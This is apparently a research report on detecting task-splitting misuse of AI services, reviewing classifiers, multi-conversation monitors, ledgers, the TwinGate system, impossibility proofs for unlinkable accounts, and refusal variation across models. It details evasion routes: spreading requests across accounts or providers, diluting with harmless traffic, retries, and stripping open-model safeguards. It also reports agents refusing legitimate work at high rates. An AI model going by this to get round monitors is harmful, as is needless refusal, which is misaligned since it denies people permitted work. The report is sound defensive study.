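### Judging an answer in its conversation

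The easiest history to use is the conversation in progress. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous version had one classifier for requests and another for answers, and testers got past it with answers that looked harmless when read without the request. The new version scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it, and repeats this as the model writes.

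The new version needed about 50% more computation because it used a larger model to check the answers. The researchers then reduced the computation with a two-stage design. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. Only exchanges that the probe scores as suspicious, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to a full classifier.

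| System | Computing cost (previous version = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious jailbreak here is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The final system has the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, but if it had the same rate as the system above it, testers would have found only one or two in 198,000 attempts. The evidence that it is more robust than the two middle systems is weak, but the saving in cost is clear. The final system's refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

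These classifiers help when A, B and C all come up in one conversation, but they were tested on jailbreaks, so the results don't measure how much the classifiers help against split tasks. In a new conversation, the classifiers have no access to the old one.

### How much does more history help?

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured how much a monitor gains from reading earlier messages. It used 582 harmful tasks for AI agents, each split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless tasks split similarly. An AI model wrote how an agent would respond to each request. The monitors were allowed to flag up to 10% of the harmless tasks.

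| What the monitor used | Split tasks caught | First flag came at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, to judge the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant passages copied from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation instead of one message at a time cut the share of missed tasks from about 22% to 4%. But the single-message monitor still caught about 78%, so many of these tasks must have included a step that looked harmful by itself. If every step is harmless alone, a single-message monitor has almost no evidence of harm.

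The last column counts a flag only if it came between the agent's first harmful act and the completion of the task. Most badly timed flags were too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that they often marked preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and that in one case nothing harmful had happened.

The monitor in the last row is the closest of the four to a running summary. One model call picks out passages and a second judges them, which costs more per message but means the second call doesn't have to process everything. Tracking suspicion may matter more than the amount of history. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over many changes to a program. Monitors that only had more history missed it, and the only one that caught it tracked the build-up of suspicious signs.

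These results are encouraging, but the test conditions favored the monitors. A false-alarm rate of 10% is far too high for a public service, and none of the results are specific to biology. Pramod and colleagues also warn that good scores are not evidence of robustness to deliberate evasion, which is what a person who splits a task to get round a lock is attempting.

### Ledgers and clusters

A ledger directly tracks which parts of a task a user has received. If a user has received A and B, and A, B and C form a completing set, the service refuses C. It can do this before the model writes anything. A safeguard that needs to read the answer must either delay it or release the beginning and risk blocking the rest too late.

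If accounts were linked and the catalogue of completing sets were perfect, a ledger would by definition stop every split task, but such a catalogue is hard to build. Sun and colleagues could build one for their experiments because they chose 91 tasks, broke them into 365 pieces of functionality and wrote automatic tests for each piece. Biology has no such well-defined list of tasks and pieces. If D can replace A, the catalogue must also include the set with D, and a user could get past the ledger with any set it omits.

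In clustering, which needs no catalogue, the service groups similar conversations and passes suspicious groups to a reviewer. Anthropic's Clio system sorts millions of conversation snippets in roughly this way, although its developers published no quantitative evaluations, according to Brown and colleagues. Clustering seems better suited to finding large campaigns than a patient individual, since someone who needs only three answers may never produce a noticeable group.

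### Hiding the parts among ordinary requests

A user can make the parts of a split task harder to find by mixing them with many ordinary requests. Brown and colleagues tested how much this dilution weakens detection. In their test, malicious users sent parts of questions that guarded models refuse to answer, while honest users sent parts of WMDP questions, which models answer freely.

Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A standard safety classifier that judged one request at a time scored 0.60 on the parts of split tasks and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89. This setting favours the defender, who wouldn't normally have such examples.

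The researchers then gave the monitors each user's history. Checking a user's most recent requests worked well when half of them were harmful, but a user could push the harmful ones out of view by then sending enough harmless ones. So the researchers instead stored each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old they were. With this buffer, a larger model, Llama-3-70B, improved from 0.71 to 0.86, while the small trained classifier improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. This suggests that a monitor needs a fairly capable model to use a history.

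The next table shows what share of flags were correct when the detectors were set to catch 90% of harmful cases.

| Harmful share of a malicious user's requests | Correct flags, judging single requests | Correct flags, judging the 30 most suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

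(The paper labels the remainder a false-positive rate, but its figures are the share of flags that were wrong, which is different from the share of honest users who got flagged.)

The comparison overstates how much better the buffer withstands dilution than the detector that judges single requests. Dilution sharply lowers the detector's figure and seems to leave the buffer's almost unchanged, but the first column appears to count requests and the second counts users. When harmful requests become rarer, the first figure has to fall even if the classifier is just as good as before, while the share of malicious users stays the same.

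The bottom rows are also hard to interpret. Brown and colleagues describe histories of up to 400 requests, but if one request in 1,000 is harmful, about two-thirds of malicious users with 400 requests would not have sent a harmful one. Either these rows used longer histories, or the monitor reached 90% by flagging nearly everybody. In every row, more than four in five of the buffer's flags were wrong. Brown and colleagues say that dilution can still raise false alarms significantly for every classifier they tried.

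### Searching everyone's requests

A retrieval system compares each new request with earlier ones from all users. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the most fully tested example, which is designed to work without information about who sent each request. A company that has this information could use the system alongside a record for each user.

TwinGate turns every request into two vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Requests with similar meanings have similar first vectors. The second vector comes from a model trained to produce similar vectors for parts of the same harmful task, even if they are about different subjects. If a new request has nearly the same meaning as an earlier one, TwinGate repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the request if its second vector is very close to that of an earlier request.

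The researchers trained and tested TwinGate on a collection of 3.62 million requests, including parts of more than 8,600 harmful tasks. It blocked at least one part of more than 76% of the harmful tasks it had not trained on, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. The first block came on average at part 2.65, by which time the attacker had one or two answers. In a related test, requiring two matching earlier requests before a block lowered detection from 77% to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%.

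Blocking one part doesn't always stop a task, because the attacker can reword the request or find a substitute. Sun and colleagues tested this with an automated attacker that kept trying. The attacker succeeded 99% of the time against an undefended model and 9% of the time against TwinGate. Rewording every part raised the rate against TwinGate to 16%, and giving the attacker full access to TwinGate's internals raised it to 18%. These are good results for a system that works without knowing users' identities.

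These results may not carry over to biology. The harmful tasks came from general safety benchmarks, and the harmless requests came from collections of everyday chat, coding and similar instructions. A false-block rate of 0.2% on that mixture is weak evidence of how often a virologist would be wrongly blocked. Repeating earlier decisions could add to the wrongful blocks, since one mistake would then apply to anyone who asked nearly the same thing.

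TwinGate is fast enough for real use. On four processors it handled about 1,700 requests a second, compared with roughly 200 for filters built on larger models. Each processor that stores vectors can hold about six million requests, or about an hour of traffic at full speed.

### Ten million accounts and a hundred attackers

Malicious users are presumably very rare, so even an excellent monitor may flag mostly honest people. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 100 of them malicious, and its monitor catches 99% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag 99 malicious accounts and about 10,000 honest ones, so roughly one flag in a hundred would be correct.

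| Detection | False alarms | Malicious accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 76% | 0.2% | 76 | 20,000 | 0.4% |
| 96% | 10% | 96 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

The last two rows use the rates from TwinGate and from the best-detecting monitor in the agent test above, as if they applied to whole accounts. For even half of its flags to be correct, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would catch only one more attacker.

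Those borrowed rates understate how many people would be falsely flagged, because TwinGate's rate is per request and people send many requests. If false alarms occurred at random, a rate of 0.2% per request would give someone who sent 1,000 requests an 86% chance of at least one. At the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured, the chance would be 39%. A monitor shouldn't flag a person over one flagged request, which is a good reason to look for patterns instead.

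The calculation depends on a guess about how many attackers there are. If there were 10,000 malicious accounts instead of 100 and the original rates held, about half the flags would be right. Nobody outside the companies has the data to say which guess is closer, and the companies may not know either.

### The biologist with a long project

False alarms fall on people whose honest work resembles what the monitor is meant to detect, and a low overall false-alarm rate can hide this. If a service has 10 million accounts and one in a thousand belongs to a working biologist, a monitor with an overall false-alarm rate of 0.1% could flag all 10,000 biologists and nobody else.

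A long research project looks much like a split task. A biologist may ask hundreds of narrow questions over several months, in separate conversations, without explaining each time what they are for. Many will concern the same organism or method. The buffer of the 30 most suspicious requests, which relies on harmful requests looking worse than most others, would fill up with the biologist's ordinary work. A ledger would do no better, because the biologist may collect A, B and C for legitimate reasons.

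Sun and colleagues included a version of this problem in their study of unlinkable accounts. They gathered 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of functionality that the attacks needed, since a monitor can't fairly treat such a request as hostile based on its content alone. But no honest user in their setup collects all the pieces needed to complete an attack. An honest specialist might, and their history could then be identical to an attacker's. The two people would differ only in their intent, which may not appear anywhere in the record.

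A vetted researcher is less likely to be malicious than a random applicant, but the vetted tier unlocks more parts of a task, so each of the few who are malicious can do more. Credentials don't guarantee good intent. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters, for example, to a scientist at an army laboratory. Shared accounts also make monitoring less reliable. Sun and colleagues point out that merging unrelated requests can make harmless ones look harmful, and a laboratory where six people use one login would merge unrelated requests every day.

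### Project records, reviewers and milder responses

A project record could supply the purpose missing from a user's history. Before starting, the researcher would state the aim, the institution and any safety approvals, and the monitor would compare later requests with that statement. Checking whether a request fits the project is easier than judging whether it might contribute to harm, and an honest virologist would presumably set off fewer alarms.

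Project records could also mislead the monitor. Good research often departs from its plan, so a strict comparison would penalize people for following an unexpected result. A malicious insider could register a real project that needs most of the same parts as a harmful one. Project records would therefore probably help more with reducing false blocks than with catching a careful attacker, but testing this would require a trial with working scientists.

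Human reviewers can weigh things that a classifier misses, such as whether a published project explains the questions. In the base-rate example, reviewing about 10,100 flagged accounts at 20 minutes each would take some 3,400 hours, or a year's work for two full-time reviewers. A large company could afford that if the flags came once a year, but a new batch of the same size every month would need about 24 reviewers who know enough biology to judge the cases.

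An automatic second check could shorten the queue. If it flagged 99% of the malicious accounts in the queue and only 1% of the honest ones, reviewers would get about 98 attackers and 100 honest users. This assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated. That is optimistic, because whatever caused the first check to flag a virologist's history will probably cause the second to flag it too. Using checks that work differently helps somewhat. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and that combining probe and classifier gave the best results.

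How a company responds to a flag matters as much as the flag's accuracy. Banning 10,000 honest users would be indefensible, while asking each of them one question about their work would be a nuisance. A company could start with a question, then have a weaker model answer the doubtful part, as Fable's fallback already does for locked requests. It could also pause access to a narrow topic until someone has reviewed the account, and suspend accounts only in cases a person has confirmed.

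Graded responses also suit monitors that flag too early. The early flags in the agent test would be mistakes if each one stopped the user's work, but an early flag that only prompts a closer look is useful because it comes before the user has received the last part. However, a mild response may let a real attacker continue, and even a question can warn an attacker that the parts look connected, much as a refusal does. A company might reasonably accept more of this risk at A than at the part that would complete the set.

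Monitors also need to treat the model's refusals with care. When the model in the agent test refused at the first harmful step, most monitors still flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations. A refused request can be evidence of intent, but a curious student who asked one bad question and got no answer shouldn't have it counted against every later request.

### What the company has to keep

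Monitoring across more than one conversation requires stored records. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and its reported monitoring across requests show that such records are already in use, but its descriptions of these measures don't include detection or false-alarm rates.

Thirty days is short compared with a research project. If the company deletes everything on schedule, it will never have both requests on file when someone asks for A and waits five weeks before asking for B. Longer retention would close that gap, but the company would hold more of everyone's conversations, nearly all of them innocent.

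TwinGate provides a rare measurement of this trade-off. Sun and colleagues say that storing vectors indefinitely would exhaust memory and violate privacy principles, so they limited the size of the store and merged similar old requests. They tested the system with the parts of each harmful task spaced as far apart as possible. When the store could hold a quarter of the traffic, the system performed almost as well as with unlimited storage. Performance fell noticeably at 15% and badly at 10%. This suggests that a company can discard a lot of a user's history before detection suffers, at least for a system that works by similarity.

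The company could also delete the conversations and keep only a ledger or summary that records that a user had received A. This would be less data, but perhaps more sensitive, since it would amount to a list of named people and the dangerous-looking things they know. If an entry were wrong, a reviewer could no longer check it against the original conversation.

Scientists have particular reasons to worry about stored histories, which may contain their unpublished results, ideas they hope to patent or information about patients. In a human review, a stranger with relevant expertise reads this material, and some scientists will have signed agreements that forbid this. If a company promises these customers that it will keep nothing, it can check requests only within each conversation, so the longest and most specialised projects get the weakest monitoring.

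Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and caution that high detection scores don't prove it is ready for real traffic. A vetted researcher may accept surveillance as a condition of access, provided the company says what it stores, who can read it and how to appeal. Surveillance is harder to justify for the millions of people who only want to understand a blood test.

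## What if the parts are spread over accounts that cannot be linked?

If the requests for A, B and C come from three unlinked accounts, each account's history contains only one innocent-looking request, so a separate ledger for each account would never show all three. The company could instead keep one ledger for everybody, but then it might refuse C to one user because two unrelated users had asked for A and B.

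In an August 2026 preprint, Sun and colleagues used mathematical proofs and an experiment to study how well any defence could do when accounts cannot be linked. The proofs give the best possible trade-off between stopping attackers and serving honest users, so they also cover monitors that nobody has built yet, provided their assumptions hold.

### Who asks and who pools the answers

A linkable group is a set of requests that the company can connect, for example through an account, their timing or their network route. An access coalition is a person or team who can pool all the answers they receive. The company can see linkable groups, but whether a split task succeeds depends on what one access coalition has received.

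An account often doesn't correspond to a single actor. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. They got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Monitoring each account separately would have split the campaigns into fragments, and treating the reseller as a single user would have grouped unrelated customers together.

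### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose three accounts ask for A, B and C, and consider two possible explanations:

| Account | Request | World 1: who gets the answer | World 2: who gets the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Ruth | Ruth |
| 2 | B | Ruth | Sam |
| 3 | C | Ruth | Tess |

Ruth has a completing set in World 1, and nobody has one in World 2. The company's records are the same in both, including the wording, order and timing of the requests. Any rule based only on those records therefore gives the same result in both worlds. If the company answers all three requests, Ruth can finish the task, but if it blocks C to stop her, it also blocks Tess.

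Better analysis of the requests doesn't solve this. Sun and colleagues prove that anything the company computes from the same records, such as a suspicion score, a summary or a draft of the model's answer, will also be the same in both worlds. The analysis may show that A, B and C belong together, but it can't show that Ruth is behind all three accounts.

The proofs therefore assume an ideal defender that lacks only that last fact. It has the complete history, exact linkable groups, unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of which part each request supplies. A real monitor working from the same records can't do better.

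The proofs don't cover how often real attackers leave records like these. If Ruth had paid for all three accounts with one card, World 1 would look different from World 2, and the company could use the difference.

### The price of stopping an attack

Sun and colleagues measure the burden on honest users in matched requests, which are legitimate requests for a part that an attacker also needs. Suppose four honest people and one attacker ask for part A, and the company can't tell the five requests apart. If it blocks one at random, it has a 20% chance of stopping the attacker and makes 0.8 false blocks on average. If it blocks all five, it is certain to stop the attacker but makes four false blocks. Either way, the expected number of false blocks is four times the chance of stopping the attacker.

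An attacker needs every part of a task, so the defender only has to block one. The cheapest choice is the part with the fewest matched requests. Adding up those smallest numbers over all the protected tasks gives D, the number of matched requests that the defender must block to stop every task. If it blocks B of them on average, then:

attack success ≥ max(0, 1 − B/D)

This limit applies to the least protected task when the attacker gets one attempt at each part. The ideal defender can reach it exactly by choosing at random between locking the cheapest part of every task and locking nothing. If B is half of D, the defender can toss a coin, and attacks succeed half the time.

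In the paper's balanced example, 91 tasks have 365 parts in total, each with one matched request. Stopping every task means blocking 91 of the 365 matched requests, or 24.9%. If the company is willing to block only 1%, B is 3.65 and at least 96% of attacks succeed.

These are percentages of matched requests, which may be a tiny part of all traffic. In one simulated traffic mix, matched requests made up 0.061% of legitimate requests, so blocking a quarter of them would affect only about 0.016% of legitimate traffic. A company could easily accept that, but the false blocks would all fall on people doing specialised work. Fable 5's original lock on most of biology was an extreme version of the same choice.

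The formula assumes that the listed parts are the only way to complete a task, so it underestimates an attacker who has a substitute for one of them. It also assumes that no two tasks share a part, which overstates the defender's burden, because blocking a shared part can disrupt several tasks. When Sun and colleagues let 80% of the parts be shared, the burden of stopping every task fell by about a quarter.

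### What retries change

An attacker can try again after a refusal, and so can an honest user. To keep a part locked, the defender has to refuse every attempt. Let R be the number of attempts allowed, β the share of matched requests that the defender blocks (including retries), and d the share it would have to block to stop every task if there were no retries. In the balanced example, d is 91/365. The limit becomes:

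attack success ≥ max(0, 1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1)β)))

| Attempts allowed | Minimum attack success if 1% of matched requests are blocked | If 10% are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 59.9% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 91.3% |

Much of this increase comes from how the formula counts false blocks. An honest user who gets five refusals uses up five times as much of the company's allowance as one who gives up after a single refusal. Sun and colleagues also give a version that counts only the honest users who never get an answer. In that version, a 1% limit leaves attack success at 96% regardless of the number of attempts.

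Full protection likewise means refusing about a quarter of honest users, with or without retries. But if each refused user tries five times, their refused requests make up about 62% of all matched requests. The share of users refused seems the better measure of harm to users, and limiting that share to 1% gave very little protection even before retries.

Retries help an attacker more when the monitor sometimes makes mistakes, as real monitors do. Suppose the monitor lets each request for a part through 30% of the time, independently of its earlier decisions. An attacker who needs three parts has about a 3% chance of getting them all with one attempt each. With five attempts at each part, the chance is about 58%.

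The attacker also learns from each decision, because a refusal shows that a request didn't work, but the company doesn't learn whether it refused an attacker or an honest user. In the simulations, an automated attacker that learned only from these decisions typically succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that never adapted. But the simulated defences stayed the same while the attacker learned. A company that updated its monitor or closed accounts would make learning harder.

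### When honest users are recognisable

Defence works much better if honest requests come from stable groups that the company recognises and the attacker's requests come from new groups. The company can then answer the groups it recognises and block the rest.

Sun and colleagues compared two arrangements of the same requests. When every honest user appeared in a new group, the defender had to block 17.5% of matched requests to stop every task. When the honest requests for each part came from one stable group, blocking about 0.8% was enough. They also tried 800 random arrangements between these extremes, with a 1% limit on false blocks. The median attack success rate was 80%, and nine out of ten arrangements had rates between 36% and 91%.

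Account history may help identify attackers among vetted institutions. A university laboratory might ask related questions from the same verified account for years, so an attacker without such a history would stand out. Account history probably wouldn't help in the public tier, because students, patients and people changing jobs all have honest reasons to open new accounts. Even among vetted users, it would make a new laboratory look suspicious at first and would not distinguish an insider at an established laboratory from their colleagues.

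The paper reports that retries weaken this defence too. With a 1% limit, the favourable arrangement stops every attack when attackers get one attempt, but at least 37% succeed with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. These figures again count refused requests. If the company counted people instead, the same formulas imply that the ideal defender could still stop every attack, so the claim that retries remove the useful trade-off is too broad. But the company would have to avoid treating an account as familiar just because it had already asked once and been refused.

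### Ten policies on programming tasks

The experiment used the same 91 tasks, which were synthetic programming jobs with a forbidden purpose. Models refused each job as a whole but supplied its parts. AI models also wrote the 11,393 matched requests, at least ten for each part.

A policy was acceptable only if it blocked no more than 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of ordinary, unrelated ones. The researchers set each policy's thresholds on separate tasks, then tested it on 21 of the 91 tasks and on 23 more from families new to the defences. The table shows the results when the attacker had one attempt at each part.

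| Policy | Attack success | Matched requests blocked | Attack success, unseen families | Matched requests blocked, unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word patterns in the current request | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Safety model reading the current request | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering across accounts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
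| Running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| AI judge with earlier requests | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Ledger written by an AI model | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known parts | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Perfect ledger for all users together | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

No policy that stayed within the limits stopped more than a few per cent of attacks. The best of them was the running summary, against which 97.6% of attacks still succeeded. On the unseen families, it stopped almost every attack but also blocked nearly two-thirds of the honest requests for the same parts.

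The perfect ledger is the most informative policy because it always correctly identifies which part a request supplies. A single perfect ledger covering all users stopped every attack but blocked more than a fifth of matched requests. When each linkable group had its own perfect ledger, there were no false blocks, but none of the attacks that used new accounts were stopped. Another comparison policy, which had information about who was pooling the answers, stopped every attack without any false blocks. This is strong evidence that the defender's main problem was that it could not tell who was pooling the answers.

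The experiment was a poorer test of the realistic policies. Four of them relied on a small AI model that read only the first 400 characters of each request. Half of the matched requests were longer than about 6,300 characters, and they all began with background material, so the model almost never reached the actual request. A better model that read each request in full would probably have recognised more parts, though it still couldn't have identified who was pooling the answers.

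TwinGate failed in the August experiment despite good results in earlier tests by the same lead researcher. The honest users that Sun and colleagues simulated for the earlier tests seldom needed the same parts as attackers, whereas the matched requests in August asked for exactly the same parts. TwinGate also initially received only the first few per cent of each request. After the researchers fixed this, it recognised parts better but still blocked nothing at thresholds that met both limits.

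The researchers also checked whether their benchmark could register a successful defence, using a fixed attack that left a learnable signal. Within the limit on matched requests, the word-pattern policy stopped about 91% of attacks, and the policy that matched requests to known parts stopped all of them. When the attacker could make one reworded retry for each part, about 99% of attacks succeeded against each policy. This drop in protection does not depend on how the company counts false blocks, unlike the change in the ideal defender's figures.

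Sun and colleagues assumed that attackers are indistinguishable from honest users and didn't test this. They repeatedly changed which of the matching requests counted as the attacker's, so a policy couldn't succeed by recognising a writing style. That was a fair way to test the theory, but real attackers may write differently, work at unusual hours or make mistakes that connect their accounts.

The high success rates also apply only to tasks that the researchers already knew could be split. They screened 491 candidates and kept the 262 for which the parts worked and fitted together, so splitting worked on only 53% of the candidates even with no defence. The logic of the two worlds carries over to biology, but the percentages don't, because none of the tasks was biological and pieces of software with precise specifications are probably much easier to join than parts of a laboratory project.

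### Can companies find the links?

Some accounts that appear separate can be linked in practice. Anthropic traced the three companies' campaigns through network addresses, details attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. In one campaign, shared payment methods and coordinated timing also showed that the accounts were connected.

But these operations involved more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account, far more than a split task would need. Anthropic could also report only the campaigns it found, and it says new accounts replaced the ones it banned.

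In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) looked for links in the content of requests instead. Their monitor groups similar activity from all accounts as it arrives, and an AI model reviews the suspicious groups. They tested it on split cybersecurity tasks hidden in simulated traffic.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
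|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The new monitor caught more attacks at a similar rate of false blocks and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. This is useful evidence that monitoring across accounts is still worth pursuing. But Brown and colleagues say the monitor doesn't solve the problem, and its advantage narrowed when they added even more harmless traffic. A public service would presumably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

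These results don't contradict the proofs. The harmless traffic came from ordinary programming and web tasks, so most honest users presumably weren't asking for the same things as the attackers, whereas many honest users in biology would be. The study also counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, even though an attacker might get past that refusal by trying again.

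### Which assumptions can a company change?

A company can avoid the limits in the proofs if it has information from outside the request records or can restrict what attackers do. Identity checks provide such information by showing which accounts belong to the same person.

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur explained why linking accounts requires somebody to vouch for identities. He studied networks of computers that know each other only through messages. Without a trusted authority, the only direct way to show that two identities belong to different machines is to give them work that one machine couldn't do alone. He showed that a machine with ten times the resources of the weakest participant can then pass as ten machines. If the tests happen at different times, it can pass as any number, because it can reuse the same resources for each one.

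An AI company can act as the trusted authority, but it needs a check that is expensive to pass many times. Phone checks are cheap to beat in many countries. According to the University of Cambridge, the average price of a text-message verification in the year to July 2025 was $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.26 in the United States, or $26 for a hundred at the US price. It was $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo-ID rules.

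Government identity documents are harder to obtain in bulk, and OpenAI, for example, lets each person verify only one account or organisation. If such a rule worked perfectly, the company could link all of a lone attacker's requests and monitor them together. The rule wouldn't stop several accomplices with genuine documents from pooling their answers, because an identity check doesn't show who else will see an answer.

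Fees or waiting periods for new accounts would weaken the assumption that an attacker can keep trying. They would hinder someone who needs dozens of attempts much more than a well-funded group or a person who succeeds with three accounts. Honest newcomers would also have to pay or wait.

The proofs also assume that an attacker can combine the answers outside the service, where the company cannot control them. A company could prevent some of this by running a biological design tool on its own servers and releasing results only for approved projects. A written explanation is much harder to control, because the user can copy it as soon as it appears.

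## Does one company's partition matter if other models answer the missing parts?

A partition applies only to one company's models, but someone who splits a task can use any model, along with search engines and the scientific literature. They might get parts A and B from one company and part C from a competitor. The partition then protects only the parts that no other available source would supply.

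A source supplies a part if it can give a correct answer and its safeguards let that answer through. The effective boundary is the union of everything that passes both tests anywhere. Suppose two companies' models can each answer A, B and C correctly, and each company locks one part:

| | First company locks | Second company locks | A user of both can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different locks | C | A | A, B and C |
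| Same lock | C | C | A and B |

When a task can be split across companies, whether they lock the same part can matter more than how many parts each one locks. In both rows, nobody could complete the task on either service alone. But if the two companies lock different parts, a person with accounts on both can get all of them. Adding a third company that locked all three parts wouldn't change either row.

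People can combine answers from many sources besides chatbots. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database of 1,196 AI models in biology, and much of what people need is in published papers. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of an earlier US government report on downloadable models, said that no model then available gave more help with weapons tasks than open sources did. Trials have since measured gains in planning, so models can now add some help that published sources don't.

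### How far refusals differ

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) measured how differently models treat the same dangerous questions. Fifteen specialists wrote 398 questions, in two grades of risk, that a model should refuse to answer for ordinary users, and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. The researchers, most of them at the biosecurity group SecureBio, asked 52 models from ten developers every question ten times. They used no jailbreaks or follow-up questions.

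The strictest model refused 96.4% of the dangerous questions and the most permissive refused 5.6%. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were all in the lower half of the range, and the strictest of them refused 47.1%. Wintermute and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread on a different benchmark, which gave AI agents research tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% across 16 set-ups. On routine, legitimate tasks, the rates ranged from 7% to 74%, and many set-ups refused legitimate work at least as often as hazardous work.

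Marshall and colleagues then counted how many of the 398 questions a person could get answered by consulting several models:

| Models consulted | Dangerous questions answered |
|---|---|
| The most permissive model alone | 379 (95.2%) |
| Two permissive models | 384 (96.5%) |
| Six models | 388 (97.5%) |
| All 52 models | 388 (97.5%) |
| Four leading closed models, July 2026 | About 60% |

A question counted as answered if the model refused it in at most six of the ten tries. This rule is sensible because a real user can ask again.

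Combining models added very little, because one model already answered nearly every question. The other 51 together answered only nine that it didn't. Combining mattered more among the closed models, which people can use only through a company's service. Adding Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.5 raised the number of answered questions by 9.3%, while Claude Opus 4.8 added none. The analysis is therefore better evidence that people can find a permissive model than that they need to combine several. The researchers also didn't test split tasks, because they asked each question whole and didn't try to join the answers.

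The 95% reflects the model's policy and is weak evidence of its knowledge. The graders, three other AI models, checked whether a reply contained the substance of what the user asked for, but not whether it was correct. Marshall and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on access to information. They measured only the second of the two tests above.

Policies also change quickly. When the researchers repeated the test on four closed models in July, weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%. GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Opus 4.8's had stayed at about 95%. A company's partition can become more or less useful because a competitor adjusted a filter. SecureBio now keeps a public tracker of these scores.

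### How far behind are the open models?

An open-weight model's refusal rate hardly matters, because users can remove its safeguards. Steph Guerra's team at RAND found that doing this was cheap and that such models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Guerra told RAND that many capable actors could get a highly capable open model and remove its safeguards. The developer can't undo this. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out that nobody can recall a model once it is available for download.

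So an open model's importance here depends on whether its answers are correct, and "quite comparable" performance could still include a gap on the hardest tasks. Marshall and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from May 2026 that open models lag the best closed ones by four months. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* uses the same figure. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that Epoch's 2024 estimate was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap has probably narrowed, though the two estimates may not measure the same thing.

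The 2024 range is so wide that a general figure may not hold for biology. An open model can trail overall and still lead on one skill. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot says its open-weight model, Kimi K3, is behind the top closed models in general but did better than Claude Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch. This is the company's claim about its own model, and it concerns software rather than biology.

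In biology the lag could be shorter than average, since most of the knowledge is in papers that any developer can train on. It could also be longer, because developers of open models may leave hazardous material out of the training data and closed companies may pay for expert data that never becomes public. A lock might also lengthen the lag, since distillers can't copy answers that the company doesn't give.

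The best direct evidence is a year-old paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025). For it, OpenAI made its open-weight model gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology to see how dangerous it could become. This version scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, released about four months earlier, on the company's internal evaluations taken together. It matched or slightly exceeded the best existing open models on biology benchmarks. These results suggest that open models were at least four months behind closed ones in biology at the time, but only loosely, because the comparison with o3 was not specific to biology.

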